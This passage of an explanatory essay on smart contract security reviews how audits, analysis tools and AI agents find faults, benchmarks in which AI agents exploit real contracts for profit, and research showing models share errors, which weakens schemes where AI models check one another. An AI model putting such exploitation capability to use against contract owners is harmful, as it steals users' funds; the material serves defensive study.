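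Landsman and colleagues found that an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share in the three months after a protocol it had audited was hacked. After six months, they could no longer detect any loss.

### What automatic tools would have caught

Many developers and auditors also run programs that search code for known types of fault. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, studied 516 vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022, most of them from Code4rena's audit contests. Of the 385 that an outside attacker could have exploited, about 80% belonged to none of the 17 types that 37 existing tools were designed to detect. The tools look for general patterns, such as a contract that sends a payment before debiting the account, while most of these faults were violations of a rule specific to one project.

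The study assumed that each tool would find every fault of the types it covered, which favors the tools. But developers may already have used such tools and fixed the faults they found, leaving mainly harder ones for the contests. The 80% therefore describes the faults that remain after ordinary development, and the tools could still be preventing many others.

The same data suggest which faults human reviewers miss. Among the faults the tools could not detect, misuse of price oracles accounted for 6% of those found in contests but 34% of those that attackers or bounty hunters found in deployed contracts. Accounting errors made up 27% of the first group and 9% of the second. The second group had only 35 faults, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that audits are particularly good at catching accounting errors, but nine rounds of auditing and a formal verification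 missed one that cost Compound more than $80 million.

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks (8%), which accounted for $149 million of the losses. All 11 were among the 13 attacks that used reentrancy, a fault developers had known about since The DAO. The tools could not detect the most common causes, which were a missing check or piece of logic (42 attacks) and price manipulation (29).

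Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that another kind of tool, which requires someone to write a specification, might have prevented 47 of the attacks. This is an upper limit because it assumes someone would have thought of the right rule. At Balancer, the formal verifiers had such a tool but left out the rule they needed.

A later study, *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025), examined 50 of the most damaging attacks from 2022 to 2025 and traced each to a main cause. It excluded attacks that involved only stolen keys or human error. Even among the attacks that exploited a contract, ordinary coding faults accounted for only 28%. Flawed economic design, failures in governance or upgrades, and outside dependencies accounted for 24% each.

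Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, tested six tools on 653 real contracts, some safe and some vulnerable. For reentrancy, the popular free tool Slither missed only 1.1% of the vulnerable contracts and took just over a second per contract. Mythril, another popular tool, missed 80%. No tool was reliable for all three types of fault tested, and the test excluded flash loan and price manipulation attacks because most tools barely detect them. The good scores therefore do not mean that tools have overcome the weakness that Zhang and Chaliasos found.

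Slither also raised a false alarm on 17.8% of the safe contracts. The share of its warnings that are correct depends on how many contracts are vulnerable, which was about half in the reentrancy test. If only 100 contracts in 10,000 were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, Slither would correctly flag 99 contracts and wrongly flag about 1,760, so only about one warning in 19 would be correct. This helps to explain why 70% of the 150 developers and auditors whom Abdelaziz and colleagues surveyed named false alarms as a reason not to trust such tools.

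### Whether published source helps attackers more

Publishing a contract's source makes the contract easier for everyone to study, including thieves. A thief needs only one fault the defenders missed. Once a fault is known, thieves can also search for it in every project that copied the code, as happened after the attacks on Cream and Balancer. But keeping the source private only slows thieves down, because the bytecode is still public.

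In June 2026 the analysis company Chainalysis reported that attackers had taken at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts without published source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists four victims: Truebit, Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million). Chainalysis thinks such attacks are becoming easier. According to Coinlive, work that used to take a skilled person days for each contract can now be partly automated across many contracts, using AI and better tools for turning bytecode back into readable code.

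These thefts prove that hiding the source is not enough to keep attackers out, but not that publishing it is safer. Chainalysis's total of $36.7 million is about 4% of the losses Immunefi counted in the first half of 2026. If contracts without published source held 1% of the money at risk, they were much more dangerous than average, and if they held 10%, they were safer than average. The share they held can't be worked out from Chainalysis's total, and AnChain's 92% has the same gap.

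Most of the sum also comes from one theft, in which Truebit lost about $26.4 million, according to The Record, through a contract whose source had been unpublished since 2021. The fault was an integer overflow, in which a number grows past the largest value the program can store and wraps round to a small one. Newer versions of Solidity prevent this automatically, and several common tools check for it in older code. If Truebit had published the source, an honest researcher or a thief might have found the fault years earlier.

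Who finds a fault first depends largely on who has a reason to look. A thief who could make $26 million can justify spending weeks on bytecode, but an outside researcher usually can't without a bounty. Chainalysis noted that contracts without published source get less attention from researchers and less coverage from bounty programmes. Hidden source also slows defenders once an attack has begun. The security company Cantina had to work through Truebit's bytecode to confirm how the theft happened.

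Publishing the source does not guarantee enough readers. Zhang and colleagues studied Code4rena contests and found that, in more than half of the cases, only one of the many participants reported the fault. With fewer people looking, many of those faults would probably have gone unreported. Publication therefore probably helps defenders most for well-funded projects with active bounties, and least for old contracts that still hold money but that nobody is paid to check. Beosin describes attackers using AI to scan outdated contracts in bulk, and counted 33 such thefts on one blockchain, BNB Chain, in the first half of 2026.

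## How well AI models find the faults that auditors miss

If AI systems start writing large numbers of plans as code, other AI systems will probably review many of them, because people won't have time. Smart contracts give some idea of how good those reviews would be, since researchers can compare the faults a model finds with those that paid auditors found in the same code.

### Eight audits repeated by AI

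*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes the newest comparison. Dedaub, a company that audits contracts, had AI agents examine the code from eight of its own past audits without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were in Solidity, one was in the Move language, and one was for the TON blockchain. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. In total, the auditors had found 61 serious bugs, meaning those rated critical, high or medium.

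Dedaub tested AI agents in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. The agents ranged from a leading model with one short prompt to pipelines that map a project, search it in parallel and try to prove each suspected bug before reporting it.

The six Solidity audits contained 22 of the serious bugs. The median agent found 45% of them, up from 23% in June. All the agents together found 73%, up from 59%. Most of the improvement came from the models themselves. A single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra did better than the full pipelines had in June.

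A pipeline still helped. The best one found 60%, although Dedaub reran it on only four of the Solidity audits. It cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. Both cost much less than weeks of work by several specialists.

Across all eight projects, the agents did much better on the worst bugs:

| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Found by at least one agent |
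| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

The medium bugs that the agents missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. The programming language also mattered. Of the 29 serious bugs the agents missed, 19 were in the one Move project, which had 28 in total. At least 14 of those 19 must have been medium bugs, since the agents missed only five of higher severity across all the projects. Some of their apparent weakness with medium bugs may therefore come from difficulty with Move.

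The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the human auditors had missed, 2 of high severity and 14 of medium severity. That brings the known total to 77, of which the auditors found 61 (79%) and the agents together found 48 (62%).

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many bugs both people and agents missed. The agents found 52% of the bugs in the human reports. If they also found 52% of the bugs that people missed, people missed about 30, and about 14 of those are still undiscovered. The true number of undiscovered bugs is probably higher, because bugs that are hard for people to find are likely to be hard for models too.

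The experiment is small, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. If any of the eight reports were already public, the models may have seen them in training. The original auditors worked without AI, so the results don't show how well people and models do together. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in Mansouri's conclusion that AI agents are not enough on their own. The conclusion is still reasonable, since even the best agent missed 40% of the Solidity bugs. Dedaub also had no commercial reason to publish 16 serious bugs that its own staff had overlooked.

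### Why five reviewers would not find 95%

If one agent finds 45% of the bugs, an obvious remedy is to use several. Suppose that each of n reviewers finds a share p of the bugs, and that what one reviewer misses has no bearing on what the others miss. Together they find

share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 45%, the formula gives 95% for five reviewers, or 21 of the 22 Solidity bugs. Mansouri mentions two plain models, several lighter set-ups and several pipelines, so Dedaub tested at least five set-ups. Yet together its agents found 16 of the bugs, or 73%, which is what the formula gives for just over two reviewers.

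In June the combined score was what the formula gives for three to four reviewers. The typical agent's score had nearly doubled by the second test, but combining agents added less than before. With only 22 bugs, this could be partly chance.

One reason for the shortfall is that some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any given bug in the easy half and a 10% chance of finding any given bug in the hard half. The average chance is still 45%.

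| Reviewers | Found if all bugs are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 83% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 83% |

The reviewers in the last column work independently. The first two or three find nearly all the easy bugs, and each one after that adds only a small chance of finding a hard one. Five reviewers together find 70% of the bugs, close to what Dedaub observed.

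Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula of this kind, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on programs written by separate teams. Applied to two reviewers with average miss rates m₁ and m₂, it is

chance that both miss a bug = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

The covariance measures the extent to which the two reviewers struggle with the same bugs. In the example, m₁ × m₂ is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. The covariance adds 12 percentage points, so the actual chance that both miss a bug is 42%.

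Ghanem argues that another reason AI models miss the same faults is that they learn from much the same public code, and so share assumptions about what normal code looks like. Choosing models from two companies does not remove these shared assumptions, because the companies' training data overlap.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it weakens any scheme in which models check one another.

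Tests on code give similar results, although missing a bug is different from choosing a wrong answer. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) had five models review 150 code samples. None of the models found anything in 19 of the samples, and using a second model alongside the first added false alarms but found few more bugs.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested eight agents on 22 contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' release. All eight agents missed the fault in four contracts. If their misses had been unrelated, their individual scores imply an average of about 0.07 such contracts, so even one would have been surprising. However, four of the eight agents used the same model at different effort settings, so the group was not very varied.

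Having one model repeat a review also has limits. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review short Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, about half of the 60% expected if each reading missed faults independently. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2%.

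The extra readings also produced false alarms, with the twenty readings flagging 36.0% of the correct programs. Operators who block a program whenever any reviewer objects will therefore reject more correct programs as they add reviewers. Requiring several reviewers to agree would reduce false alarms, but would also dismiss faults that only one reviewer noticed.

Some faults may go undetected no matter how many models review the code. Of the faulty programs, 57 were not flagged in any reading by Dong's three model families. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these, the written task did not settle what the program should have done. A reviewer with no specification at all is even worse off and can only check the code against itself, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out.

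Extra reviewers can still help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs to one specification and ran them on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This was a large reduction, but much smaller than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

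A different kind of check may add more than another model reading the same text. Ghanem recommends conventional analysis tools and formal proofs, which do not share a language model's blind spots for the types of fault they cover. AI can help build them. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits used agents over six months to write analysis tools and a formal model for Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no developer tools. The tools found a flaw that could have let someone forge signatures and steal users' funds. Work on the formal model also produced 95 proofs about Miden's core library. A separate program checks each proof and should catch any mistake by the AI that wrote it.

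### Finding one fault and finding them all

Dedaub's agents performed well enough to worry contract owners, but not well enough to be relied on to approve a contract. Mansouri explains this by comparing an audit with a bug bounty. A bounty hunter can look at any project and gets paid for finding one serious bug, while an auditor has to find as many as possible in a given project and then say whether it is ready for release.

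An attacker is in a similar position to a bounty hunter. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) quotes Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, as saying that "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit".

Dedaub's Solidity projects had between three and four serious bugs each on average. For a contract with four, and an agent with a separate 45% chance of finding each:

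chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.55⁴ ≈ 91%

chance of finding all four = 0.45⁴ ≈ 4%

The same agent would nearly always find something to exploit but would almost never complete the audit. This gap shrinks but remains if some bugs are much harder to find than others.

Attackers can also tell more easily than auditors whether they have succeeded, because they can run an attack on a private copy of the blockchain and see whether their balance goes up. Auditors have no such test for whether they have found the last bug. But an attacker has to turn a fault into a working theft, while an auditor only has to describe it. Tests of AI agents therefore measure attack and review separately, and the early ones disagreed about which was harder.

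Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the first of these tests, SCONE-bench, in 2025. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code, some starting money and an hour on a private copy of the blockchain, and it succeeds if it ends with more money than it began with. With up to eight attempts per contract, at least one of ten models succeeded on 207 of the 405.

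A model might have remembered a famous theft, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The three best models together succeeded on 19 of these, or 56%. The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Each model found two new faults, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all these contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so an attacker would have made a small profit.

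*EVMbench*, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, also tests review. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious faults from 40 audits, mostly open contests, and three tasks: finding the faults, repairing them, and exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Agents did worse at finding faults, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. The best agent found 45.6%, according to a version of the study that Peng and colleagues cite. *EVMbench* concluded that the main obstacle was finding faults, not exploiting them.

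Two security companies disputed the results within weeks. OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training ended, so a model could have learned the answers. It also examined some of the newer faults in the test and judged that four rated "high severity" could not be exploited, so a model would have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

Peng and colleagues, whose group included BlockSec, repeated the test with 26 combinations of model and agent software. The best score for finding faults was 47.5%, close to the original best, but the models ranked very differently. On the 22 recent thefts, the best agent identified 65% of the faults. Five agents made 110 attempts to exploit these faults, and all of them failed. Peng and colleagues took this as direct evidence against the claim that finding faults was the main obstacle.

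The zero is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were new to it. The tests' different rules probably explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues made agents fetch information from the blockchain and prepare the tokens they needed, whereas SCONE-bench supplied the source and the money and allowed eight attempts.

Later models did better anyway. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real thefts, using copies of the blockchain from just before each one. When told which function was faulty, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% for exploiting it, a measure of how much of the original attacker's profit it reproduced. It scored 37.5% for finding the fault without that help.

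Review scores also rose. When Gao and colleagues reran EVMbench in May 2026, GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of the faults, and 80.8% when it could consult a library of 83 sets of written instructions for auditing contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.7% and hardly improved with the library, because it never opened any of the instructions.

Even with the library, only a third of the problems GPT-5.5 reported matched a known fault. Some of the others may have been real, since the test gives no credit for faults that the human auditors missed.

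These scores probably overstate how well the models work as general reviewers. In Dedaub's later test, the best agent found 60% of the Solidity bugs, even though it used newer models. The comparison is loose, because Dedaub counted medium bugs and EVMbench includes only more serious ones. But OpenZeppelin's objection about training data applies even more strongly to the rerun, because the models were newer.

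### How long an audit stays useful

If a contract's developers fix every fault that today's models find, an attacker who uses the same models will mostly be looking for faults that those models tend to miss. This can protect the contract for a while, but the protection weakens when a better model comes out.

Dedaub's results show how soon that can happen. In June, all the agents together found 13 of the 22 Solidity bugs, so a team that relied on them and fixed all 13 would have released code with nine serious bugs. Four months later, newer agents found at least three of those nine. In the ack3 data, by comparison, the closest relevant audit was typically 18 months old.

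Xiao and colleagues expect the time between a contract's release and its first attack to keep shrinking as models improve and costs fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the text a model had to process to produce a working attack fell by about 70%. They also calculated that the money models could steal in the test had doubled every 1.3 months. That figure is less reliable, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and they expect the trend to level off.

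They argue that defenders can counter the danger by using the same agents. Developers can run the latest models on a contract before release, when attackers may not have seen it and faults take little work to fix. At Dedaub's prices, a single-prompt review of 10,000 lines costs less than a restaurant meal, so a team could afford to repeat it for every change and every new model.

This is a strong answer for unreleased code. For a contract already on the blockchain, a new review helps only if somebody receives the warning and can act on it. Xiao and colleagues discovered two faults in such contracts. They found no way to contact the developer of one, and four days later an attacker used the fault to take about $1,000. The developers of the other did not respond, but an anonymous rescuer recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

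Defenders also have to repair the faults they find, and models are worse at this than at finding them. Huang and colleagues tested repairs on 94 contracts whose owners could replace the code. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still allowed past legitimate transactions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept all the legitimate transactions working in only 1.1%. Most of its repairs had the same defect as the version of Box that refuses every withdrawal.

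Each new review also creates work for people. The Ethereum Foundation's advice on running agents against one's own code, *triage is the product* (2026), treats the search as the easy part and sorting real faults from "confident-sounding noise" as the hard part. In Dedaub's test, more than four of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit turned out to be minor. A developer has to read all ten to find out which, while an attacker can have a program try each one on a copy of the blockchain and keep whatever makes money.

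## Safeguards that limited the losses

When an attacker finds a fault that every reviewer missed, the loss depends on how fast money can leave and whether anyone can stop the transfers or recover the money.

### Delay and the fork of 2016

The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in the attacker's child DAO for at least 27 days. The 27 days ended around 14 July, but the ether was still there six days later, when Ethereum's users took it back.

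On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, proposed freezing the stolen money by having Ethereum's software reject any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its child DAOs. The developers eventually went further, with a *hard fork*, a change to the network's rules that older versions of the software do not accept. Computers that install the change end up with a different ledger from those that refuse it.

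A blockchain adds transactions in numbered batches called blocks. Under the plan described in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the new software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its child DAOs into a refund contract at block 1,920,000. Members could then exchange every 100 of their tokens for one ether. Wilcke wrote that "no decision is the right one", and an online vote, counted about four days before the fork, would decide whether Ethereum's main software applied the change by default.

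The fork took place on 20 July. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), it moved about 12 million ether, and roughly 85% of miners, who then produced Ethereum's blocks, adopted it. The attacker had taken only 3.6 million. *White-hat* hackers, who break into systems to protect them, held much of the rest. Fortune (2016) describes a group of them called Robin Hood that had set out, in effect, to steal the money back. The fork changed only the balances on its list, so everyone else's payments since the attack still stood.

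Some users objected that Ethereum had promised nobody could interfere with the ledger in this way. *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) explained that "code is law" meant that blockchain transactions are final, and had nothing to do with whether theft is a crime. On this view, the fork had forced an invalid state onto the ledger. The objectors' founding declaration (Ethereum Classic, 2016) promised a blockchain free from third-party interference. Ethereum Classic conceded that rescuing The DAO's members had felt right at first, but argued that it damaged immutability and *fungibility*, the principle that all coins are interchangeable. If a majority can cancel one person's coins for a good reason, other holders have to trust that its later reasons will also be good.

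The objectors kept running the old software, and Ethereum became two blockchains. The Ethereum Foundation backed the one that adopted the fork, which kept the name ETH, as Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). The other became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen ether. People who used both had to guard against *replay*, in which someone copies a signed payment from one blockchain and submits it on the other.

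Developers can deliberately create a delay with a *time lock*, which makes a contract wait for a fixed period before carrying out certain instructions. Trail of Bits recommends time locks, along with pauses and rate limits, to contain unforeseen types of attack. A time lock suits rare actions such as changing a contract's code, but it would make exchanges and flash loans unusable. It also delays repairs. The DAO's slow procedures kept the ether within reach, but they had stopped members from adopting a new version before the attack.

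### Pausing Balancer's pools

A *pause* lets a chosen group stop most of a contract's activity. Balancer could pause its older pools only during the first six months after it released the contract that created them. In 2023, its linear pools were robbed. The following spring, Balancer's *Payload PR*, a proposal to its token holders, argued that a pause covering all the affected pools could have prevented any loss. It proposed version 6 of the composable stable pool, which a group of key holders could pause until February 2028. The existing version 5 pools could no longer be paused.

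At 07:46 UTC on 3 November 2025, the monitoring service Hypernative detected abnormal swaps. About 20 minutes later, every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen, according to Rekt. AMBCrypto reported that the freeze protected $19.3 million. The losses were mainly in version 5 pools, according to SecurityWeek.

A longer period for pausing would have saved only some of that money. The attacker could empty a pool in a single batch of swaps, so a pause 20 minutes after the first alert could protect only the pools the attacker had not yet reached.

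Several groups recovered money by other means. The Berachain figure comes from crypto.news' *Berachain restores funds lost in Balancer hack*, and the others come from a proposal to Balancer's token holders by Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

| Who recovered it | How | Amount ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens | Used its emergency powers to take the tokens back | 19.7 |
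| Berachain | Halted its blockchain and got the money from a white-hat hacker | 12.8 |
| Balancer and Certora | Emptied vulnerable pools before an attacker did | 4.1 |
| Other white-hat hackers | Took money at risk and returned it | 3.9 |

These come to about $40 million, while Rekt gives a total of $38.4 million. Rekt also reports that Polygon's operators refused to process the attacker's transactions, and that Sonic, another blockchain, froze the attacker's accounts, though about $3 million in tokens still reached Ethereum from Sonic. The attacker took most of the money, about $91.5 million, on Ethereum. Balancer couldn't pause the version 5 pools there, and nobody halted Ethereum.

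A white-hat hacker who rescues money may have to exploit the same fault as the thief, which is legally risky. Balancer had therefore published terms in advance, promising rescuers 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per rescue, if they returned everything first and proved their identity. Rescuers on the Arbitrum network returned about $49,000 but gave up their reward by not completing the identity checks. One forum user asked what the next rescuer would conclude from those checks.

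People also argued about how to return the money to its owners. Xeonus and 0xDanko wanted owners to claim their share within 180 days and release Balancer from liability. Some users replied that Balancer should simply send people their own money. The vote on the proposal is listed as failed.

### Stopping and rewinding a blockchain

Berachain's exchange was a copy of Balancer. About two hours after the attack began, Berachain's validators, the operators who produce its blocks, stopped the entire blockchain. They did this so that its developers could prepare an emergency hard fork, according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). The white-hat hacker who held the money then returned all of it. The halt affected every Berachain user, including people who had never used the exchange.

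Cronos shut down its blockchain after an attacker emptied Tectonic's lending pools in one transaction in August 2026. The attacker began sending money to Ethereum about three minutes after the theft. Cronos's team noticed the theft after roughly 36 minutes, but its validators did not stop the blockchain until 103 minutes after the theft. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) found that the attacker's last transfer went through 83 seconds before the shutdown.

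The validators then restarted Cronos from the block before the attack. This erased 10,961 blocks and restored about $111.2 million, according to The Block. Another $9.19 million had already left and could not be restored. (Bitquery traced $8.3 million of ether in the attacker's accounts on Ethereum.)

The Ethereum fork had changed only selected balances, but Cronos's rollback cancelled every transaction made over nearly two hours. It also returned the $5 million the attacker had put up as collateral.

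A rollback can also leave a bridge between blockchains short of money. Suppose Alice moves $100 from one blockchain to another, and the operators of the first then roll it back to before the transfer. She now has $100 on each, and the bridge doesn't have enough money to cover both. Flow, another blockchain, abandoned a rollback after a $3.9 million theft in December 2025, partly because bridge operators warned of such doubled balances, according to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*. Flow instead planned to destroy the counterfeit tokens and keep everyone's legitimate transactions. This required temporarily giving one account powers that do not normally exist, Cryptonewz (2025) reported.

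### Limits on amounts

A *rate limit* restricts how much can leave a contract in a given period. Suppose that no more than C can leave in any period of length W, and that defenders need time T to stop an attack. The attacker can take C at once and the same amount again each time a full period has passed:

largest loss = C × (⌊T ÷ W⌋ + 1)

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

Tectonic held about $122 million in deposits. If it had limited outflows to $6 million in any hour, the attacker could have taken $12 million before the actual halt at 103 minutes, half at the start and half an hour later. If Tectonic had also been able to pause itself when Cronos's team noticed the theft after 36 minutes, the largest loss would have been $6 million. Either loss is close to the $9.19 million that escaped, and neither safeguard would have required anyone to erase other people's transactions.

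A rate limit depends heavily on somebody watching. By the same calculation, the attacker could have taken everything within about 20 hours under this limit if nobody had noticed the theft.

Honest users would need the same 20 hours if they all wanted to leave at once. Someone with $6 million could also block them by depositing and withdrawing the money each hour to use up the allowance. A contract could prevent this by counting only net withdrawals, but then an attacker who deposits money first could take out more in a single hour.

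A *cap* limits how much a contract can hold, so it limits losses even when people react slowly. On the day The DAO was attacked, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in most contracts until they had more experience or better tools. The DAO had raised about fifteen times that amount. Splitting that money among 15 contracts with the same code would have helped only if somebody had stopped the attacker before the last one was reached. A cap also has to cover every way tokens can enter the contract. An attacker got around Venus's cap by donating tokens.

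### Checks during execution

A contract can also test an invariant every time it runs. In Solidity, a developer can write the test once and attach it to every function:

```
modifier staysSolvent() {
    _;                                      // the function's own code runs here
    require(assetsHeld() >= debtsOwed());   // if this is false, undo everything
}
```

Because a failed `require` cancels the whole transaction, the attacker gets nothing, and nobody has to notice the attack or vote on a response.

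Daejun Park, an engineer at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, calls for a move from "code is law" to "spec is law". Developers would try to prove a system's most important properties before release, then write those properties into the contract as checks that every transaction must pass. Park writes that "almost every exploit to date would have tripped one of these checks".

The thefts in the earlier sections give this claim mixed support. The table considers only a solvency check, which asks whether assets cover debts.

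| Case | Would it have stopped the theft? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The DAO | Yes | The fund owed its members one ether per 100 tokens, and the ether left while the tokens remained |
| Cream | Yes, if it ran after Cream recorded both loans | The two loans together exceeded the collateral |
| Euler | Yes | The donation left the account's debt larger than its collateral |
| Curve in 2023, Balancer | No | A share is a claim on whatever the pool holds, so the pool never owed a fixed amount |
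| Mango, Tectonic, Nostra | No | The collateral covered the loans at the price the contract used |
| Bybit | No | The signers approved the replacement of the wallet's code, and any check in it would have gone too |
| KelpDAO | No | The contract could not see how many substitute tokens existed on other blockchains |

A check that The DAO held at least one ether per 100 tokens would have worked only until the fund started to spend money on projects, because that legitimate spending would also have taken its holdings below that ratio.

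A better rule could have stopped the Curve and Balancer thefts. After the Balancer attack, Certora identified two properties, one of which was that the value of a share must never fall. That property would have worked as a check during execution as well as in a proof. But somebody has to think of the rule first. Chaliasos and colleagues put the upper limit for tools that need a written specification at 47 of 127 attacks, far below Park's "almost every exploit", for which Park gives no count.

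Security specialists raised other objections in DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch ‘code is law’*. Gonçalo Magalhães of Immunefi said that extra checks make each transaction more expensive, which could drive users to cheaper competitors, and that checks cannot cover attacks the developers did not foresee. Felix Wilhelm of the security company Asymmetric Research said that for many real hacks it is difficult or impossible to write a rule that catches the attack without blocking normal use.

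Balancer's rounding shows why Wilhelm's problem is hard. Calculations in a pool are approximate, so a rule that allowed no fall in the value of a share might block honest trades. Suppose the developers let each swap reduce that value by up to 0.1%. Rekt counted more than 65 tiny swaps in one attack transaction, and 65 reductions of 0.1% would take about 6% of the share's value without breaking the rule. Running the check once at the end of each batch would catch this, but the developers would have to expect an attack made of many small steps.

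A rule that is too strict can also do serious damage. If a rounding error left Box one wei short of its recorded balances, the solvency check would cancel every withdrawal, and depositors could not get their money until someone fixed the shortfall.

### Emergency powers as targets

Unlike checks written into a contract, which run without anyone's permission, pauses, recoveries and rollbacks depend on people with special powers. Users have to trust those people not to misuse their powers or lose control of them. Balancer's pause proposal acknowledged that outsiders might coerce the key holders into pausing its pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them.

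Under the proposal, users can still withdraw from a paused pool, and a pause that nobody renews ends no later than six months after the four-year period. Someone who stole the pause keys could therefore stop Balancer's business for a long time, but could not use them to take its users' money. StakeWise's power is more dangerous, because a group that can take tokens from a thief can presumably take them from anyone. The attacker at Tornado Cash targeted the power to change the system.

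Rollbacks involve the broadest power. Cronos could stop quickly because it has relatively few validators, many of them controlled by the exchange Crypto.com (White, *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*). Critics said the halt showed how little independence the network had. The Ethereum fork took 33 days of public argument, and about 15% of miners still did not join it. Recovering stolen money was therefore much slower on Ethereum, but no single company could have ordered the change.

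## Where the comparison with AI plans holds and where it fails

The contract cases are useful evidence about AI systems only if plans written as code can fail in similar ways. The invented Python plan below pays a company's invoices. Nobody has tested it, so the judgements about it are inferences from the contract cases.

```
 1  from office import invoices, ledger, rates, report
 2  from paylib import pay
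 3  LIMIT = 10_000                            # dollars
 4  def run():
 5      for inv in invoices.approved():
 6          if ledger.is_paid(inv.id):
 7              continue                      # go to the next invoice
 8          rate = rates.get("EUR", "USD")
 9          dollars = inv.euros * rate
10          if dollars > LIMIT:
11              report("too large", inv.id)
12              continue
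13          pay(inv.supplier, dollars)
14          ledger.mark_paid(inv.id)
15  run()
```

The first two lines load code that other people wrote. The plan then goes through the invoices that a manager has approved and skips any that the ledger lists as paid. It converts each amount from euros to dollars and sets aside any invoice above $10,000. For the rest, it pays the supplier and then marks the invoice as paid.

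### Four faults in fifteen lines

Lines 13 and 14 pay first and update the record afterwards, as The DAO did. Sirer compares The DAO to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. A normal cash machine could work that way safely, because nobody can start a second withdrawal in between. A reader can tell from the script alone that the invoice plan can go wrong without an attacker. If the connection drops after the bank has accepted a payment but before line 14 runs, the next run will pay the invoice again because it is still recorded as unpaid.

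Swapping the two lines, the usual fix in a contract, works less well here. When a payment fails in a contract, the network can undo the whole transaction, including the change to the record. If the invoice plan marked an invoice as paid and then crashed before sending the payment, the mark would stay and the supplier would get nothing. A better fix would be to send the invoice number with each payment and have the bank refuse a second payment with the same number. A reviewer cannot tell from the script whether the bank does this.

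The second fault is a library that calls back. Suppose `pay` notifies other programs of each payment, and one of them runs the plan again in response. The new run starts before the first reaches line 14, so it pays the same invoice again, much as Cream approved a second loan before recording the first. A reviewer can see from the script that line 13 calls outside code before the ledger is up to date, but would have to read `paylib` and find out which programs receive its notifications to learn that this code calls back.

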